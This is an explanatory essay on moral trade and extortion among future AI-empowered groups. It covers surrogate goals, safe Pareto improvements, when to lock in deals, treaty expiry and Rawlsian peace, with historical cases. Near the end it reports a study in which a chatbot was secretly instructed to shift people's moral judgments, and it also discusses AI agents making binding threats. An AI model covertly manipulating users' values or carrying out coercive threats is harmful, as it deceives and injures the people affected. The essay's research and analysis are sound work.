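| Build farms she has no use for unless Bob pays | Yes | No | Threat |

Bob can't observe the answer to the second question, so a group can present a threat as an offer by taking up a harmful practice before anyone pays it to stop.

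Alice could also threaten to stop doing something good, such as funding a sanctuary. If she stops, Bob is no worse off than if she had never existed. Forethought worries less about such threats, because Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob by causing harm, without giving up any more herself.

### Why openness and commitment help extortionists

Moral trade depends on groups telling each other what they care about. Paul could not have made his deal if Victoria had hidden her concern for animals. But an extortionist can use the same information to decide what to threaten and roughly how much to demand. Groups that object to something wherever it happens are especially exposed. A group that only wants to follow its own customs at home can guard its borders, but if a group objects to suffering in computer programs, anyone with enough computing power could threaten to cause such suffering.

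Many threats fail today because they are not believable. Once Bob has refused to pay, mistreating the animals would cost Alice money and gain her nothing, so Bob has reason to doubt that she would do it. An AI system that carried out the threat automatically would remove this doubt. It could also make a promise to retaliate against treaty violations more believable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that AIs able to verify each other's decision procedures might find aggressive commitments more attractive for this reason, though they could also verify cooperative ones.

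A believable threat does no direct harm if the target gives in. The worst outcomes come when one side has committed itself to refuse and the other to punish refusal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If neither can see the other's commitment in time, their demands will add up to 120 percent. Each could promise to back down if it discovers a conflict, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

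### What executed threats could cost

Suppose a future would be worth 100 if groups put all their resources to good use, but they spend 1 percent carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does as much harm as a unit put to good use does good, the total value is 99 − 1, or 98. If it does 100 times as much harm, the total is 99 − 100, or −1. The table extends this calculation, which comes from Forethought.

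| Harm per unit, relative to the good a unit does elsewhere | 0.1% spent on executed threats | 1% spent | 10% spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.8 | 98 | 80 |
| 10 times | 98.9 | 89 | −10 |
| 100 times | 89.9 | −1 | −910 |

Executed threats can cancel the gains from trade well before the total value of the future falls to zero. If trade doubled that value from 50 to 100, and resources spent on executing threats did 100 times as much harm as they would otherwise do good, spending just under half a percent of all resources this way would wipe out the whole gain.

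The hundredfold figure could come from a group's values, since some people think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. A group with such values needs no further evidence for the figure. The figure could also come from the physical world, if some terrible things turn out to take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Nobody has good evidence for this, because it depends on future technology.

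The 1 percent figure is only a supposition. Forethought does not estimate how often groups would carry out threats. It says that it has not looked into the subject much and that little has been published about it, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats could encourage them. Well-informed groups might carry out very few threats, because Alice wants Bob's resources and punishing him only costs her money. But the same reasoning suggests that states should almost never fight wars, and they do, because they misjudge each other or can't make binding promises.

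The calculation counts against trade only to the extent that bargaining causes the threats. Bargaining clearly would cause some of them, since Alice would have no reason to mistreat animals if Bob had no way to pay her. Threats can also do damage even if nobody carries them out. If the people with the best values are the least willing to threaten others, they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

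How much executed threats matter also depends on the moral view. Some views limit how good the future can be, while others hold that more resources could always make it better. Views with a limit differ in how they combine good and bad. Some add up all the good and bad before applying the limit, so a few terrible places in a vast and happy universe hardly change the total. Others count good and bad separately. Suppose the good can add at most 100 and the bad can subtract at most 100. In a large enough universe, even a small fraction of resources might be enough to reach the limit for bad things, leaving a total of zero even if the good has also reached its limit.

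Forethought asks which views imply that the future would still achieve most of its possible value if groups spent a small but meaningful share of resources carrying out threats.

| Moral view | Would the future be mostly great? |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, good and bad added together, bad things do not weigh much more | Likely |
| Ceiling, good and bad added together, bad things weigh much more | Unlikely |
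| Ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely: zero at best if the bad has a matching limit, and probably negative if it has none |
| No ceiling, bad things do not weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely if other groups' uses of resources do little for this view |
| No ceiling, bad things weigh much more | Unlikely |

Forethought thinks that if groups could prevent such threats, trade could lead to a mostly great future on all the views with a ceiling, so it recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that takes considerable sacrifices. The number of rows in the table doesn't indicate how likely each view is to be right, but a group that is still reflecting can't rule out settling on one of the vulnerable views.

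### Refusing to pay and banning threats

If Alice were certain that Bob would never give in, she would have no reason to threaten him. But refusing most of the time may not deter her. Suppose she gains 10 units when a threat succeeds and loses 1 when it fails and she carries it out. She then gains on average by threatening Bob as long as he gives in more than one time in 11. If he gives in one time in 10, she still gains slightly on average, and she carries out nine of every 10 threats.

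A firm commitment to refuse threats has its own dangers. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that extortionists might punish a group for making one, to discourage others from doing the same. They would target whatever the group really values. The group also has to tell threats from offers, or it will turn away the farmer who would have closed her farms for a fair price.

Countries already have laws against extortion. Threatening violence is often a crime, and courts may cancel a contract signed under duress. But if the law allows a cruel way of keeping animals, Alice can threaten to use it without threatening a crime. Forethought takes the gaps in existing law as a sign that it may be very difficult to draw an objective line between bargaining and extortion. A treaty could not simply ban all conditional threats, because groups may need to threaten retaliation to deter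 each other from breaking it. A narrower ban would have to define what each group was entitled to, which is often what they are fighting over.

Groups could instead ban the worst acts, whatever the motive. If Alice is indifferent to animals, a ban on mistreating them takes away only her ability to threaten Bob. She may still demand a lot in return for giving that up.

### Giving extortionists a harmless target

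Another approach is to accept that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in a blog post in 2017.

Bob could let an AI agent negotiate for him and give it a surrogate goal, an extra aim of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The agent cares about this as much as it cares about the animals, and Bob proves this to Alice. She can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to mistreat animals. The agent gives in as often as it would have before, so she loses nothing by switching. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she makes a useless sphere and no animals are mistreated. If every threat carried out in the earlier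 calculation had been of this kind, the total would have been 99 instead of −1.

Bob still loses resources whenever his agent gives in. The method also works only if Alice believes the agent has really changed. After the change, the agent has a reason to hide its dislike of spheres to avoid being threatened with them, so Baumann suggests announcing the change beforehand. The agent might also adopt another surrogate goal to deflect such threats, or stop caring about spheres altogether, unless it has committed to making no further changes.

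The two threats must stay about equally attractive to Alice. A sphere of that size takes almost 900 kilograms of platinum, so a rise in the price could send her back to threatening animals. If spheres became too cheap to make, Bob would attract more extortion. Private information makes this balance harder to strike. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive different threats are.

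Alice might also threaten the animals and the sphere together to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests that the agent should dislike larger spheres more, so that Alice can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one instead. Another problem arises if many groups care about animals and each chooses a different surrogate goal. A threat to make one sphere then puts pressure on only one group, while a threat to animals still puts pressure on all of them.

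Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to pay for damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version.

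Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples of the desired responses worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate prompts. The first had the model check whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. The second had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one. The third had it respond to the rewritten version without seeing the original, so it could not refuse just because the threat was harmless.

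The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, it changed the models' decisions by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

These experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. The researchers also had to write prompts to make the models' ordinary behaviour suitable for the test, because in early trials some models seemed never to give in, while others often gave in even to pointless threats. The study tested only the targets' responses, so it can't show whether an extortionist would trust the surrogate goal enough to threaten it.

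### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that want the same oil-rich desert. Each lets a commission of experts decide what to do. Both commissions will raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Each commission then chooses whether to demand the desert, and if both do, the countries go to war.

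The two parliaments can improve on this without predicting what the commissions will choose. Each orders its commission not to raise an army, provided the other parliament does the same. Each also tells its commission to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. In the table, Aliceland's score comes first.

| What the commissions choose | Result with armies | Scores the commissions must use without armies | What the countries really get without armies |
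|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choices with the same scores as before, so they should decide in the same way. Whatever they decide, neither country does worse than it would have with armies, and both do much better if their demands clash. The countries don't have to agree on a fair division of the desert, which Nash's bargaining rule would require.

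This argument assumes that removing options that are always worse doesn't affect how the commissions choose among the rest, and that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are reasonable for a commission that follows its instructions. But if Aliceland's commission secretly used the country's real scores, it would always gain 1 point by demanding the desert. Bobbesia therefore needs to know how Aliceland's commission really makes its decisions.

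Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for promises that others can check by watching what happens. In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each must choose between sending its navy and making a diplomatic claim. Each writes its choice on paper. They reveal the papers together and then follow a lottery they have agreed on for that combination of choices. If both wrote "navy", the lottery might send them to war or give them joint control. Neither side has to change its goals or trust the other's, but both must be willing to fight a war they would rather avoid if the lottery requires it.

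A newer paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), replaces the war with a payment. Suppose two countries would score −9 each in a war and a total of 6 in any peaceful outcome. They agree that if their written choices would have led to war, they will keep the peace and pay an outsider 24, which lowers their total from 6 to −18, the same as in a war. They therefore have the same reasons for caution as before, but nobody gets killed. They sell the right to this payment in advance and share the proceeds. An outsider who thinks war has a one-in-36 chance should pay up to two-thirds of a point for it.

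This would be difficult for great powers. They would need an outsider who could collect an enormous debt from them but could not influence their choices, and they might prefer to fight rather than pay. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested payments between the players themselves in randomly generated games, 50,000 of each size. Payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to adopt.

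According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group might also refuse an improvement that would benefit everyone because the other side may demand more when conflict becomes less destructive. For example, the other side might ask for 60 percent of a resource when it would have asked for 50 percent if it had expected a real war. One response is to accept the improvement only if the other side can show that its demands are no higher than they would otherwise have been, which brings back the problem of counterfactual trust.

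The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that an agent may have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands while expecting any threats to be aimed at a harmless target has less reason to moderate those demands. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. If they forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve the change, the system can't adopt a surrogate goal.

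## Should groups make lasting deals before they have finished reflecting?

Bob can bargain because he knows that he cares about animals, but a group that is still reflecting may not know what it will care about in a century. A lasting deal could bind it to views it later drops. It might do better to wait, especially if careful thought would bring the groups to agree, leaving them little to bargain over.

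### Would reflection end the disagreement?

Reflection might bring groups closer to agreement. Many moral disputes rest on factual ones. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and AI advisers could help them find out who is right. Advisers could also point out errors in reasoning that a person would admit at once. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) adds that humans and AI might converge on some moral judgments because both can reflect by testing their judgments against reasons and counterexamples.

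In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways that even humans, aliens and AIs could come to hold the same moral view. The arguments for the correct view might be much better than those for any other. Or having a good experience might incline any being to believe that the experience is good, whatever that being valued before.

But they doubt that most people would converge. People with very different worldviews now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because these help with almost any goal. Once technology can provide nearly anything, someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied may build very different lives. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close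 after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

Social pressure also explains some of today's agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If groups no longer needed each other's approval, their values might diverge again.

If there are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe, people may come to share the same moral beliefs, but the truth could seem alien to them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing it would motivate them to act on it. Internalists think that anyone who believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to it, while externalists think someone could believe it and not mind stealing at all. Forethought sees a problem either way. If internalists are right, people may avoid learning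 truths that would make them act against their own interests, and if externalists are right, everyone could learn the truth without changing how they act.

Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. On one anti-realist view, what is right for a person depends on what she would want after ideal reflection. People would then start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. One person might trust her first intuitions, while another might give up his for a simpler theory. If there is no objective standard for reflection, neither has made a mistake.

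Some people won't want to follow the conclusions they would reach through reflection at all. A man might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought, he would give the money for his partner's birthday present to strangers, but he will probably still buy the present.

These arguments mainly give reasons to doubt that groups will agree completely. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, so even small moral differences matter a great deal. Peace requires less agreement, because two groups could give up on converting each other by force and still disagree about how to use a galaxy. But neither group can be sure in advance that reflection will make the other more tolerant.

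### Deals that work only early

Groups that wait until they have finished reflecting lose the chance to make some deals, which are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Similarly, a homeowner can't insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them: 1 unit scores 0, 10 units score 1, 100 units score 2, and 10,000 units score 4. The gamble has an average score of 2, the same as 100 guaranteed units, while an equal division would give each side 5,000.

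Each side would accept anything above 100 units, so they can bargain over the remaining 9,800 of the 10,000. Forethought calls this the surplus. It shrinks as the odds become less even.

| US chance of winning | Guaranteed units worth as much to the US as the race | Guaranteed units worth as much to China as the race | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
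| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept equal shares as long as neither had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. Above that, the stronger side would insist on more than half.

Forethought shows that waiting for news about who will win lowers the expected surplus from a deal, whatever the starting odds, provided that both sides share the same estimate and update it rationally. This is true even when the news might make uneven odds more even. Suppose the US has an 80 percent chance of winning, and news next year will either reduce this to 60 percent or make a US victory certain, with equal probability. The surplus would be about 9,700 at 60 percent and zero if a US victory were certain. The average is about 4,850, compared with 8,409 for a deal now. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out, but the other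 can offer it a larger share for signing now.

The gain depends on the logarithmic values, because two powers with linear values, like the paperclip and staple makers, would gain only by avoiding the losses from a fight. The winner also has to keep its promise once it no longer needs the deal. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful parties have often broken such promises.

This deal is closer to insurance than to moral trade, since two powers with identical moral views would also want it. But it leaves both able to make moral trades later. It also gives each a reason to make the loser's terms bearable, because neither knows which will lose.

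### Bets on resources and on moral truth

Groups may also be unsure how much there will be to share. In another of Forethought's examples, two people will each have 100 units if resources are plentiful and 10 if they are scarce, with equal probability. One person is risk neutral. The other is more cautious, valuing resources logarithmically, and agrees to give the first person 30 units if resources are plentiful in return for 8 if they are scarce.

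| | If plentiful | If scarce | Worth as much as a guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder person, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Bolder person, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Cautious person, no deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Cautious person, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

People could make similar deals for moral reasons. Someone who wants to help wild animals might give up resources in futures where they could do little for the animals, in exchange for more resources in futures where the same amount would prevent more suffering.

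Forethought also describes bets on which moral view will prove right. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the correct view is one that counts the total wellbeing in the universe, in which case each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good as it otherwise would. Ben has no strong moral view and just wants resources. Each will have 50 units. Ben promises Ava all of his units if that view proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. The number of units he expects to have rises from 50 to 50.4, and the good she expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

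Ava can't gain much more than this from one partner as rich as she is, because the trade can at most double what she holds. If she could trade with a large market of people like Ben, she could gain up to about tenfold. This limit comes from the one-in-ten chance that the view is correct, and it would be about the same even if the view made resources a billion times more valuable.

Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben could decide who won the bet by agreeing in advance on an AI model, the wording of the question and some tests of the model's fairness. If the model reached no conclusion, the deal would lapse. But if anti-realists are right, the model may have nothing to discover, and its answer may depend on how its developers trained it. If Ben loses and the same reflection persuades him, he should be glad that Ava has the resources. If it doesn't persuade him, he must give up everything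 because of a verdict he rejects, and a powerful group in that position might refuse.

### What groups might regret

In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets. According to Forethought, they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. The sellers may well have preferred the cash at the time, so each sale could have looked like an improvement to both sides. A group that feared an attack might likewise sell its claim to distant galaxies for help with its defence, and it would have no way to earn the galaxies back.

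Regret alone doesn't show that a deal was a mistake. A homeowner who buys fire insurance loses money if the house never burns down, but the decision may still have been sensible. Forethought is more concerned about people who later realise that they reasoned badly, even given what they knew at the time.

Reflection adds a harder problem, because the group that has to keep a promise may be very different from the one that made it. Suppose a group that cares only about the Earth's ecosystems gives up distant galaxies for almost nothing. A century later, its members want to create as many happy lives as possible, and they need those galaxies more than anything else. Some of the people who signed the deal may have died, others may have altered their own minds, and the new members never agreed to it.

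A group can account for the chance that its values will change when it decides what offers to accept. Suppose it values some galaxies at 1 today and thinks there is a 10 percent chance it will later value them at 100. If it gives its possible future values full weight, it should refuse any offer worth less than 10.9. But if it regards the change as a corruption, it may ignore those values, or even sign early to stop its successors from acting on them.

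### Thinking while competing

Bargaining could also affect reflection. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Paul Christiano worries that people who compete for power will change in whatever ways help them win, adopting ideologies that spread easily and handing decisions to whichever AI is available first. Their values may then have little to do with what they would have chosen after thinking freely.

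Groups could pause their competition while they reflect, but that would mean halting any economic development that might give one side an advantage. Christiano suggests separating competition from reflection instead. Each group's AI systems would earn and defend money while its members took their time deciding what they wanted. Later, the members would tell the AIs how to use the influence they had built up. This works only if the AIs are loyal and compete well enough that the group loses nothing by thinking slowly.

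Christiano doesn't expect groups to separate reflection from competition completely. Groups learn from talking to each other, but they can also manipulate each other. If they reflect separately to avoid this, they may find it hard to negotiate in good faith later. And if they talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one group may become far stronger before they reach an agreement. That is a reason to make a deal early, as Forethought recommends, but rushing to settle precise terms could disrupt their reflection.

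AI could make manipulation easier. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, mostly young adults, to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed.

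Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion, though nobody seems to have asked them directly. The chatbot also lowered high ratings and raised low ones. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Still, a change in someone's view of a manager who promotes a relative is much smaller than a change in what a whole society lives for.

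Competition may also help people reason well. In a discussion of the essay, Wei Dai suggests that good habits of reasoning spread partly through conquest and the fear of it, so societies that no longer had to compete might drift into error. Dai guesses that bad deliberation will destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that about 10 percent will be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to failures that are harder to avoid.

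Christiano thinks the avoidable losses would come mainly from people locking in a poor view, so he leans towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI will make possible. Forethought wants to make some early commitments easier. Early deals that committed groups to very little could satisfy both.

### Why an expiry date can restart a race

Groups can limit a commitment by giving it an end date. Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again before the deal ends. But whichever group is stronger at that point could get better terms.

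Suppose two powers share resources equally under a deal that is about to expire, after which they will divide another 100 units according to their strength. Each can spend 5 units on weapons first. If neither does, each gets 50. If only one does, it gets 70, or 65 after subtracting the 5 spent on weapons, and the other gets 30. If both do, each is left with 45. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both arm. If they expect this, they may start arming years earlier, and the deal could collapse before it expires.

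Something similar happened to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Any party could end it on 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In its notice, which the State Department has published, the Japanese government denied that it intended to expand its navy. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed regret on behalf of the United States but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

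The powers prepared before the limits ended. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, President Roosevelt had already persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships. Time reported that Britain's navy minister asked Parliament for an extra $51.5 million for 1936, while the treaty was still in force. In November 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons.

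The end date was one of several causes. Japan wanted equality with the other two navies, and by the mid-1930s governments had found that building warships could help revive an economy. But a 1930 treaty had promised another conference five years later, and in the meantime the treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy drove its supporters out of influential positions.

Treaties can also lapse with nothing to replace them. The United States and Russia have had no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces since the New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Woolf, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, 2026). Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mention a reported understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp,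 *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Forethought gives the Antarctic Treaty (1959) as an example of a deal that allows for later doubts. It has a review clause but no expiry date. Since 1991, 30 years after the treaty took effect, any of the main parties has been able to call a conference to review it. If the conference approves a change that doesn't take effect within two years, any party can leave by giving two years' notice.

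The Antarctic Treaty also removes one reason to race for territory. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some claims overlapped. The historian Beck quotes a British official who thought "fear of chaos" over these claims was a principal reason for the treaty. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can strengthen its claim, so building more bases would not entitle it to more land later. The foreword to a book by Klotz warned that the treaty might face major revision in 1991, or even end. Instead, the parties signed a protocol that year making the continent a nature reserve.

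Antarctica was an easy case because no country could use it to conquer the others. AI-empowered groups could agree that building data centres would give them no claim to a larger share. But the data centres would still make them stronger, and a group could become strong enough to ignore the agreement.

### Caps, exits and leases

Groups could also limit how much they commit. Forethought suggests, for example, that nobody should be able to stake more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. In the two-power example, this cap would preserve most of the benefit. Suppose the winner promises to leave the loser 1,000 of the 10,000 units. Each side would value an even chance of 9,000 or 1,000 units as much as a guaranteed 3,000. If they race without a deal, the equivalent figure is 100. Even a promise of 100 units would raise it to about 995. The winner would also have less reason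 to break a promise to give up a tenth of its resources than a promise to give up half.

A deal could also include terms for cancelling it. Courts already release people from some contracts that they signed under duress or by mistake. Forethought proposes that parties could agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model decided that one of them had judged it badly, given what it could have known. But any party that lost out would have a reason to claim that it had misjudged the deal. If parties could also leave because their values had changed, a group could fake such a change. And cancelling a deal doesn't always undo it, because a group can't return a star whose fuel it has burned.

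Groups could also trade the use of resources without giving up ownership. A group could lease out a star system for a thousand years and decide later whether it wanted the system back. But by then the tenant might be too strong to evict, or might have used up everything of value.

Forethought suggests that early deals could settle who owns resources and leave open how the owners will use them. Each group could then act on whatever it concluded after reflecting. But this would exclude much of moral trade, which involves promises about how resources are used, such as a promise not to run programs that contain suffering. Groups could make such promises for a few years at a time. Letting one expire would be less dangerous than letting an arms treaty expire, because running more of these programs would not usually make a group stronger. However, the group selling the promise might run more of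 them before each renewal to raise its price.

Groups might not need to settle the terms early. In an online reply to Forethought's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that they could agree on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. Another commenter, OscarD, suggests that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together and each have some influence over its decisions. This approach would bring back the risks of depending on one guardian.

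Christiano suggests that, long after the competition ends, groups could divide resources according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned who won. The winner might control the AI that makes the prediction, so the weaker group would be safer if it already had some territory and computers of its own.

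## Can a peace built on bargains last without shared principles?

A weaker group that keeps its own territory and computers still depends on its neighbour's reasons for leaving it alone. The neighbour may think that it would lose too much by attacking, or that attacking would be wrong. The first reason disappears if the neighbour becomes strong enough to win with few losses. Rawls therefore thought that a lasting peace needs the second reason.

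### If one side becomes dominant

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposing aims. Sensible negotiators choose terms that neither state would gain by breaking. Each state then keeps the treaty out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But both remain ready to pursue their aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

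In an overlapping consensus, each side thinks the rules are right, though for its own reasons. Rawls imagines three people who support a constitution that guarantees freedom of religion. One belongs to a faith that teaches that belief must be free. Another follows Kant or Mill and values freedom as part of a wider moral theory. The third has no complete moral theory, but thinks fair political cooperation normally matters more than whatever conflicts with it.

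Rawls distinguishes the two kinds of peace by asking whether each side would still support the rules if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, because both believed that a ruler had a duty to suppress false religion. Rawls doubts that utilitarians can be relied on to pass it, since they might conclude that restricting a few people's liberties would produce the most welfare overall. A dominant group of total utilitarians could use the same reasoning to justify interfering in its neighbour's galaxy.

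Rawls also explains how a truce could grow into a consensus. People first accept toleration reluctantly, because the alternative is endless civil war. Once it is settled law that nobody may ban anyone's religion, they have less to fear from losing power. They begin to trust their opponents after seeing them keep the rules year after year. Few people have beliefs that answer every political question, so most can come to value the rules without first working out whether their religion requires them. If they later notice a conflict between the two, they may revise their religion instead of rejecting the rules. Rawls suggests that people find it hard to keep believing that those they have long cooperated with are damned.

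Groups that are still reflecting may find this easier than groups with settled values, because they have more room to adjust. A group whose AI systems pursue one fixed and complete goal, like the paperclip maker, cannot adjust at all. Rawls expected the change to take generations, but one group could gain a decisive lead in AI much sooner.

### In defence of the truce

The political philosopher John Gray thinks a good truce is enough. According to a Hoover Institution review, his *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) contrasts two projects. One, which he associates with John Locke and Rawls, is to design a single ideal regime for everyone. The other is to create institutions under which different ways of life can coexist. Gray prefers the second because he believes there are many human goods and some cannot be compared in value. On this view, a monastery and a trading city could both be good places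 to live, and neither community would need to convert the other.

Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, objects that a warrior class might rather dominate its neighbours, or die fighting, than live in peace. Groups that want peace may also disagree about what it involves. One group may see sending missionaries as ordinary contact, while the group that receives them sees an intrusion. Any agreement that deals with such cases will need rules about speech, conversion and leaving a community. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, had already argued that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi would look more like liberalism than Gray supposed.

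Ferrara replies in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* that Gray misreads Rawls, who offered the overlapping consensus as an ideal to work towards. If so, groups could start with Gray's truce and hope for Rawls's consensus later, though the truce would have to last until then.

Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that a peace built on bargains can last even if everyone acts only from self-interest. She rejects Rawls's comparison of such a peace to a treaty between states. States that sign a treaty have no government above them, whereas groups that agree to a democratic constitution create one and expect control of it to change hands. A group that loses an election can accept the result because it expects to do better over time by staying in the system.

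Suppose a party gets 7 points a year in government and 3 in opposition (these numbers are invented). If it starts a war, the winner gets 8 points a year from then on and the loser gets nothing. The table shows each party's average points per year over the long run.

| The party's position | If it accepts elections | If it fights |
|---|---|---|
| Wins half of all elections and has an even chance in a war | 5 | 4 |
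| Never wins an election and has an even chance in a war | 3 | 4 |
| As above, but guaranteed posts in government add 2 points a year | 5 | 4 |
| Wins half of all elections and has a 90% chance in a war | 5 | 7.2 |

In the first row, power changes hands at every other election on average, and neither side has a reason to fight. The last row is the case Rawls feared. Basu answers that nobody can overthrow a democracy alone. A leader who tries needs organised supporters, and other citizens can stop him if they expect one another to resist.

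Basu takes four conditions for such a pact from the political scientists Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast. The pact must limit what the government can do, and everyone must expect to be better off under it. People must also be willing to defend the parts that benefit others, and must expect others to do the same for them. A leader with loyal AI soldiers and officials would need far fewer supporters, so these conditions could hold among ordinary citizens without stopping him from breaking the pact.

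### Augsburg and Nantes

Two religious settlements show what can happen when the balance of power changes. By 1555, the Catholic emperor Charles V and the Lutheran princes of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German territories, had fought intermittently for nearly a decade. Charles defeated the Lutherans in 1547, but a revolt backed by France drove him back in 1552. Neither side could expect to destroy the other, so they made the Peace of Augsburg, which let each prince choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave.

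The Empire then avoided a general religious war for 63 years. But the peace gave no rights to Calvinists, who soon won over several princes. The two sides also disagreed about whether a bishop who became a Protestant could keep the territory he ruled, and this dispute led them to fight over Cologne in the 1580s. Catholics had a majority in the Diet, the Empire's assembly, so Protestants did not trust it to settle such disputes. By 1609 each side had a military alliance, and in 1618 a revolt in Bohemia set off the Thirty Years' War.

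In 1629, with his armies winning, Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return all the church property they had taken since 1552. Rawls's argument would lead us to expect this from a side that had become dominant. The order was a mistake, because it frightened Lutheran princes who had stayed out of the war, and some of them joined Sweden after it invaded in 1630.

The Peace of Westphalia (1648) repaired the old bargain. It included Calvinists, and in most territories it protected the property and worship each faith had in 1624. A prince who converted could therefore no longer make his subjects follow him. When the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. Catholics and Protestants in the Diet could also meet separately on religious questions, and both groups had to agree to any decision.

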